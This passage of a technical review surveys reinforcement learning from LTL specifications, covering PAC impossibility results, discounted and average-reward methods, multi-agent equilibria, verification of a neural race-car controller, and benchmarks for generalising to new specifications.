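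In the dissertation's definition, an algorithm outputs a policy after every step, and the PAC guarantee limits how many of these policies are bad. Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90% confidence, to output at most 1,000 bad policies, and consider its first 2,001 steps. If δ is 1 in 20,000, there is a better than 90% chance in either environment that no floor gives way during those steps, in which case the algorithm observes exactly the same thing in both. Together, the two 90% figures imply at least an 80% chance that every floor holds and the algorithm outputs mostly good policies for the safe-hall environment, and the same is true for the safe-room environment. These two outcomes exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to 160%, and no algorithm can meet the guarantee. The same argument rules out any limit larger than 1,000 if δ is made small enough.

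This proof covers safety, but the dissertation says a modified version works for reachability. In the 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and his co-authors sketch a version that turns the pit into the goal. They say that any single policy must have zero probability of success in one of the two environments, which is not quite right. A robot that waits in the hall for much longer than 1/δ steps and then moves to the side room will almost certainly reach the goal in both. The argument works if δ is chosen after fixing how the algorithm behaves, because any given wait is too short for a small enough δ.

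*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes a pair of environments that are hard to tell apart. In the first, the agent starts in a waiting state, where one action leads to the goal with probability *p* and the other leads to a trap with probability *p*. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. In the second environment, the two actions are swapped. Any policy is as likely to reach the goal in one environment as it is to fall into the trap in the other, so its two success probabilities add up to 1. It therefore cannot do better than 0.5 in both, although the best policy for each environment always succeeds. If *p* is one in 100 million, an agent that takes a million samples has a 99% chance of never leaving the waiting state, in which case it can only guess which action is right.

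Yang and colleagues, working at the same time as Alur and colleagues, proved a stronger theorem. An LTL formula has a PAC algorithm if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid the obstacle" are not, because a run that hasn't reached the goal may still reach it, and a run that has been safe so far may still hit the obstacle.

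Neither theorem rules out learning such tasks. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually leave the waiting state and find out which action is right, but there is no way to know in advance how much exploration will be enough. Jothimurugan acknowledges that existing algorithms often work well in practice and suggests that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. The proofs depend on very rare events that decide the whole task, but safety requirements are often about such events.

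The lack of robustness also limits reductions. Jothimurugan proves that no sampling-based reduction of the kind described above can turn "always stay safe" into a discounted reward and guarantee that every policy nearly optimal for the reward is also nearly optimal for safety. This matters because learning from a finite number of samples usually produces only nearly optimal policies.

### Knowing something about the environment

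A PAC guarantee becomes possible again if the agent has some information about the transition probabilities. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use a number of steps, *T*, that they call the recurrence time. Any run in a finite MDP under a fixed policy eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves. Whichever policy the agent follows, the run will with high probability have visited every state in such a group twice within *T* steps, so the agent will usually have seen the behaviour that continues for ever.

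Their algorithm, ω-PAC, counts how often it has tried each action in each state. It explores by assuming that any state-action pair it has not yet tried often enough leads to success. It stops when its current policy can no longer reach such a pair within *T* steps. The number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with *T*, the number of states and actions, and the required precision.

The polynomial can still be large. Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid in which the agent had to keep returning to two squares and avoid a trap. Combined with the automaton for the task, the grid had 12 states and 4 actions, and *T* was 19. Their formula requires about 71 million samples of a state-action pair before the algorithm treats the pair as known, and the program ran for about 40 minutes. The algorithm guarantees a success probability within 0.3 of the best possible. Every policy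 they observed was optimal, so the required number of samples is probably much higher than necessary.

The user also has to know *T*, or a bound on it. Perez and colleagues show how to calculate a bound from the smallest non-zero transition probability, but it is very loose. For the grid, where that probability appears to be 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

For reachability, the agent can rely on a more intuitive number, the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the target on runs that get there. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) proves a PAC guarantee for an agent that knows this number. In the four-state example with ε = 0.01, it is 101 steps for *a*₂. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends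 the idea to two-player games and shows how to derive a time limit from such a number. If the average is at most *L*, a limit of 2(*L* + 1) divided by the tolerance changes the probability of success by at most half the tolerance. For *L* = 101 and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 2,040 steps, and the agent can then use an ordinary algorithm for tasks with time limits.

An engineer may well be able to estimate how long a delivery should take, but is much less likely to know the smallest transition probability in a warehouse. If the time estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

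### Changing the task

A designer who has no such estimate can impose a time limit, which makes every formula finitary and so restores PAC guarantees. The limit then becomes part of the task and can change which action is better. In the four-state example with ε = 0.01, *a*₁ is better for any limit below 70 steps, and *a*₂ is better from 70 steps on. A time limit also removes distinctions that LTL can make. On a run that ends, "always eventually *p*" (patrol) and "eventually always *p*" (reach *p* and stay) both mean only that *p* is true at the last step.

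Jothimurugan also worked on a version of LTL that still applies to infinite runs but gives later events less weight. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives each time operator a discount factor λ below 1. "Eventually *p*" is worth λⁿ if *p* first becomes true at step *n*, and "Always *p*" is worth 1 − λⁿ if *p* first fails at step *n*. Joining two formulas with "and" gives the smaller of their values.

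They prove that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic. Events far enough in the future hardly affect the value, so the algorithm can cut each run off at a step it calculates from λ and the tolerance, which is step 459 for λ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. It then stores in the state the full history of what has been true so far. The number of possible histories can double with every step, so the algorithm is not practical. If the operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. In their example, the longer the agent is held up in one state, the longer it should stay in the next, so it has to keep count of a delay that could be any length.

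The results are much better if all the operators share one discount factor. It is then possible to build a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards, whose total discounted reward equals the value of the formula on every run. Any standard RL algorithm can learn from this machine, and an optimal policy needs only finite memory.

This does not contradict the impossibility of translating LTL, because the discounted formula describes a different task. In the four-state example with λ = 0.9, discounted "Eventually *s*₁" is worth 0.45 for *a*₁ and about 0.07 for *a*₂, so the agent again prefers the action that fails half the time. The effect on safety can be worse. In the warehouse task, "Eventually *g* ∧ Always ¬*o*", with λ = 0.99, a robot that reaches the target at step 10 scores about 0.90 whether it never hits anything or crashes at step 300, because the "Always" part is still worth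 0.95 after that crash and only the smaller value counts. A designer who means "always" would need to set λ very close to 1, and the algorithm would then need much longer runs.

### Giving up the deadline for learning

The remaining option is to keep LTL's original meaning and accept that there is no limit on how long learning may take. Researchers then use the long-run average of the rewards instead of a discounted sum, so early rewards no longer count more than later ones. For "eventually reach the goal", the agent can receive 1 at every step after it reaches the goal. The average then tends to 1 on runs that succeed, however long that takes, and is 0 on the others.

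Patrols are harder. Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only the labels of states, such as "at *b*", works for "Always Eventually *b*" in every environment. A patrol that keeps returning to *b* satisfies the formula even if its visits are far apart, but the machine may reward it less than one that returns often. A policy that patrols often but sometimes fails can therefore get more reward than one that patrols rarely and never fails. They left open whether a machine designed for a particular set of states and actions could succeed, and whether any algorithm for LTL converges to an optimal policy without extra information.

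Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, answered yes to both. Their translation does need the reward machine's memory, which they show with the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. After its visit, the car drives around elsewhere for ever. A car that never visits the station can drive the same way, and if rewards depend only on the current move, both cars have the same long-run average reward. A reward machine that counts visits can reward them differently. Building the machine doesn't require the transition probabilities, so at least for average rewards, the result also settles another of Jothimurugan's open questions, whether any reduction from LTL to rewards can do without them.

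Le and colleagues then learn the policy by approximately solving a sequence of ordinary discounted problems. The policies approach the optimum, but there is no general bound on how long this takes. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee with a method that reveals more about how the learning converges. The method starts from PAC algorithms that require a quantity such as the smallest transition probability, and refines an estimate of that quantity during learning. The estimate eventually becomes good enough, but the impossibility proofs still apply, so no learning algorithm is guaranteed to detect that point in every environment.

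## Do the methods extend to several agents, new tasks and safety proofs?

DiRL trains one agent for one specification and estimates how often the finished controller succeeds by running it many times. But other agents may share the environment and have conflicting goals, or the task may change after training. Successful test runs, however many, also don't prove that a car will never hit a wall. Jothimurugan worked on all three problems between 2021 and 2023, each time by splitting long tasks into short ones.

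### Agents with conflicting tasks

*Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own SPECTRL specification. Agent *i*'s score *J*ᵢ(π) is the probability that a run of the joint policy π satisfies that agent's specification. The joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own score by more than ε by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Social welfare is the average of the scores, and the aim is to find an ε-Nash equilibrium with high welfare. A planner would want such a policy for agents that follow a plan only if it serves their own interests.

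The main example is an intersection with four cars. The black car is heading south, and the blue, green and orange cars are heading west, with blue in front. Black's goal is to cross before green and orange, and their goal is to cross before black. Blue's goal is to cross before black and stay a car length ahead of green and orange. None of them may crash.

The cars can't all succeed. The next best outcome is for every car except black to succeed, which gives a welfare of 0.75. But blue has to leave a gap behind it, and black can drive into the gap and cross before green and orange. Black gains by breaking the plan, so it is not an equilibrium. The algorithm rejects it and eventually finds an equilibrium in which black and blue succeed, with a welfare of 0.5.

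The algorithm, HighNashSearch, first generates plans by training the agents as if they were cooperating. For every subset of the agents, it combines their abstract graphs into one, learns a joint policy for each edge, and links these policies into complete plans. It uses subsets because some agents may have to fail. It then ranks the plans by welfare and checks them, starting with the highest.

The check determines whether the other agents can deter each agent from leaving the plan. Everyone follows the plan until one agent deviates, and then the others switch to a punishment strategy that makes that agent's score as low as possible. This gives a two-player game for each agent, between that agent and all the others. If the agent can still gain more than ε by deviating, the plan fails. In the rejected plan, for example, the other three cars cannot stop the black car from benefiting from the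 gap. The games have a fixed time limit, so a PAC guarantee is possible, and any plan that HighNashSearch returns is an ε-Nash equilibrium with high probability.

The definition does not require the punishers to be willing to carry out their threat. It allows a threat to crash into a deviating car, because a collision would count as a failure for that car. This is a known weakness of Nash equilibria, but it matters more when the agents are vehicles.

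Jothimurugan compares HighNashSearch with two other methods in his dissertation. Nash value iteration (NVI) estimates the transition probabilities, then works backwards from the last step and chooses the equilibrium with the highest welfare at each step. In multi-agent QRM, each agent learns separately from its own reward machine, with no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium. Each method had ten runs per task, with a limit of 24 hours. The table gives the average welfare for some of the tasks:

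| Task | HighNashSearch | NVI | Multi-agent QRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents in one lane, two of them racing each other | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| The four cars described above | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The same, but blue need not keep its distance | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Five cars in two competing groups | 0.58 | 0.05 (7 runs finished) | Timed out |
| Three cars whose goals are compatible | 0.90 | 0.98 (4 runs finished) | 0.23 |

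HighNashSearch did best when some agents had to fail. With five cars, at most three can succeed, so its score of 0.58 is close to the maximum of 0.6. When every agent could succeed, NVI often did as well or slightly better, although some of its runs did not finish. Both methods found equilibria in which no agent could gain more than about 0.02 on average by deviating. With multi-agent QRM, an agent could gain between 0.20 and 0.99 in all but one of the tasks that finished.

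HighNashSearch does not guarantee the highest possible welfare. If the blue car does not have to keep its distance, it could wait in the middle of the intersection until the green and orange cars catch up, closing the gap and letting three cars succeed. HighNashSearch never generates this plan, so it returns one in which two succeed. The environments are also small, with finitely many states. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their specifications. The five-car task took about 62 million simulation steps.

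### Proving that a neural network won't crash

HighNashSearch checks its plans by sampling. In a 2021 EMSOFT paper that also forms a chapter of his dissertation, Jothimurugan, Ivanov and others sought a proof instead. They studied a simulated version of F1/10, a small autonomous race car steered by a neural network, which must get around a track without touching the walls.

A verifier has to cover every position from which the car might start, so at each step it calculates the set of states the car could be in next. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler, slightly larger one. The next step starts from this larger set, which includes states the real car could never reach, and the errors build up. If each step made the set 5% wider, it would be 2.7 times as wide after 20 steps and about 130 times as wide after 100. Long before the 100th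 step, the set would overlap a wall and the proof would fail, even if the car always stayed in the middle of the track.

The solution comes from Hoare logic, a method for proving programs correct one piece at a time. Jothimurugan and his co-authors divide tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree left and right turns, and 120-degree left and right turns. Each kind has a pre-region, where the car may enter, and a post-region, where it must leave. The proof then has two parts:

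1. From every state in a segment's pre-region, the car reaches the post-region without hitting a wall.
2. Every state in a post-region is also in the pre-region of whichever segment comes next.

Together these show that the car is safe on any track built from the five kinds of segment, however long. They also show that it keeps completing segments rather than stopping partway. Errors no longer build up over the lap because each segment's proof starts again from the pre-region. Straights can be any length above a minimum, so they need an extra proof by induction that the car keeps returning to the same small range of positions and headings while moving forward.

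A program finds the regions from simulated runs, starting with small boxes and enlarging them whenever a run ends outside the next box. Both this program and the verifier can fail. The researchers repeated the procedure three or four times, with different rewards, before they could verify a controller. They wrote these rewards by hand, with separate terms for steering angle, distance from the middle of the lane, progress and crashes. This part of the work still involves the kind of reward design that SPECTRL was meant to avoid.

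Splitting the track also made training easier. The researchers trained one small network for 90-degree turns and straights and another for 120-degree turns, and mirrored them for left turns. They compared these with single networks trained on an entire track. None of the single networks completed a safe lap, even with up to eight times as many neurons per layer. In learning curves averaged over five runs, the small networks learned quickly and steadily, even counting the training steps of both, while the single networks never settled on a stable policy. Jothimurugan acknowledges that a larger network or a different reward might have done better.

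They verified two versions of the car. The first is given its exact position and heading relative to the track. The second has only LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams, and needs six more small networks to identify the kind of segment it is in. These networks can, for example, mistake a distant sharp turn for a straight, because the LiDAR's range is only 5 metres. The proof covers such mistakes because it applies to the controller and these networks together.

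The verifier divided each pre-region into small pieces and checked them separately:

| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position, 90° right | 24 | 258 seconds |
| Exact position, 120° right | 24 | 285 seconds |
| LiDAR, 90° right | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| LiDAR, 90° left | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| LiDAR, 120° right | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| LiDAR, 120° left | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |

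Verifying the LiDAR turns took about 36,500 hours of computation, or 19 days on the 80-core machine if each core handled one piece at a time. The neural networks accounted for only about 5% of that time. A bigger problem was that a beam could hit different walls from different points in the same set, so the verifier had to split the set and follow each case. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The proof for the other car took about four hours in total, including the straights.

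The delay between decisions also added to the work. The controller decides ten times a second, so at 2.4 metres per second the car travels 24 centimetres between decisions and can enter a new segment before the controller reacts. Ignoring this delay would have reduced the number of pieces per turn from 1,000 to 20.

The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the car, with four equations for position, heading and speed, constant throttle and no skidding. The LiDAR has 21 beams instead of the usual 1,081 and measures distances perfectly. The track is 1.5 metres wide with straight walls and no other cars. The LiDAR car must enter each segment at exactly 2.4 metres per second, pointing almost straight ahead and within a strip about 10 centimetres wide. A real car would break some of these assumptions, so the result is better evidence that the proof method scales to long tracks than that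 a physical car would be safe.

### Training for any order of subtasks

On a track with unknown segments, a controller that turns left successfully may still leave the car badly placed for a sharp right. The researchers dealt with this by rewarding the car for returning to the middle of the lane after most turns. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) made this problem part of the learning problem itself in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*. They define a task as a sequence of subtasks and train one policy for each subtask, aiming to make the worst result over all sequences as good as possible.

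Policies trained for the best average result could still fail on some tracks. If a set of policies always succeeded on 99% of tracks and always crashed on the rest, its average success rate would be 99%, but its worst-case success rate would be zero. Testing every track is impractical, since five kinds of segment give nearly 10 million tracks of ten segments.

Jothimurugan and colleagues therefore treat training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner chooses the subtask policies, and an adversary chooses the order of the subtasks. If the left-turn policy tends to leave the car close to a wall, the adversary can follow it with the segment that is hardest from there. To do better, the learner has to change how the car finishes left turns or how it handles the next segment from a bad position.

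They propose two algorithms for this game, one that adapts existing multi-agent RL methods and an asynchronous one that can train the subtask policies in parallel. Both outperformed the best existing methods in two environments with continuous states and actions. These results are weaker evidence than the race-car proof, which covers every sequence, because an adversary in training may miss a bad one.

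### Tasks that change step by step

Robust subtask learning can handle subtasks in a new order, but the subtasks themselves stay the same. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) considers subtasks that change in a regular way. Its main example is a robot arm that moves a tower of eight blocks to another place, one block at a time. Each pick-up point is one block lower than the last and each drop-off point is one block higher, so every block needs slightly different movements.

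Their algorithm, GenRL, learns a rule that turns the policy for one block into the policy for the next. If *w*ᵢ is the list of weights in the neural network for task *i*, the rule used in the experiments is

*w*ᵢ₊₁ = κ₁ ⊙ *w*ᵢ + κ₀,

where ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own coefficient. For example, if a weight is 0.5 for the first block and its two coefficients are 1.1 and 0.02, it becomes 0.57 for the second block and 0.647 for the third. GenRL can apply the rule as often as necessary without further training.

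Such a rule cannot describe a sudden change, for example when going around the other side of an obstacle becomes quicker. GenRL avoids this problem by using the abstract graph, which has the same shape for every task in the family. It learns a separate rule for each edge, then learns which path to use for each task.

GenRL trained on the top four blocks and then moved the bottom four, and no other method tested moved all eight. In a navigation test where the starting point moved but the goal stayed fixed, GenRL solved 10 unseen tasks, while the best method that used a single policy for every task solved 3. When the start and goal moved together, the single-policy method PSMP did better, solving 8 unseen tasks to GenRL's 4. The tasks in that test were nearly identical, so they required little adaptation.

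GenRL becomes unstable with more training tasks because it adjusts the coefficients using the combined rewards from all the tasks, which can conflict. *Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* (Subramanian, Roy and Bansal, 2026) presents an algorithm called DIBS, which first trains a "teacher" policy for each training task with any RL method. It then adjusts the coefficients until the policies they generate choose the same actions as the teachers. This second step is behavioural cloning, or learning by imitation, and needs no rewards.

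The teachers have to be similar enough for one rule to connect them, so DIBS penalises each teacher for having weights far from those of the previous one. On a simulated drone, the best run solved 26 unseen tasks with this penalty and 3 without it.

Across all tests, the share of tasks that DIBS solved was 3.82 times GenRL's for training tasks and 6.19 times GenRL's for unseen ones. Training always included the first and last tasks of a family, so every unseen task lay between two training tasks. This is easier than the 2024 block test, in which GenRL had to solve tasks beyond the range of its training tasks. The environments are also simple, with two to five numbers describing the state. A poor teacher for one task can spoil the rule for the others.

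### How well current methods handle new specifications

GenRL and DIBS keep the form of the specification and change what its predicates refer to, whereas most other research on generalization keeps the predicates and changes the formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the second kind of generalization, with 19 environment variants. An agent must reach some letters or coloured zones and avoid others, in an order given by an LTL formula. The letters and zones change position in every episode. The agents include a moving point, a wheeled car, a four-legged robot and a robot arm.

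The benchmark compares five methods that train one agent to follow many formulas. DiRL, GenRL and DIBS are not among them. These are the results for the coloured zones:

| Method | Success, familiar kinds of formula | Success, unseen formulas | Safety violations, unseen formulas | Safety violations, endless patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% | Not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% | 46% |
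| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% | Not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 4% |

Four of the five methods did much worse on unseen formulas, many of which were longer than those in training. GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL committed many more safety violations on patrols, which SPECTRL cannot express. Guo and colleagues attribute GenZ-LTL's low violation rate to its explicit safety constraint. Like DiRL, GenZ-LTL works on one subgoal at a time, but its policy takes the current subgoal as an input. The group that built the benchmark also developed GenZ-LTL, so other groups still need to confirm its lead.

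Success rates fell with more complicated robots, cameras instead of LiDAR, and moving zones. With several agents, even GenZ-LTL succeeded only 69% to 80% of the time, although the test ignored collisions between agents. The methods had trained on single agents, and they could not handle tasks in which one agent must wait for another, because the agents could not communicate. The arm tasks involved reaching and avoiding regions but no grasping. Guo and colleagues also list adapting to new predicates as an open challenge. GenRL and DIBS address this problem for regular families of tasks.
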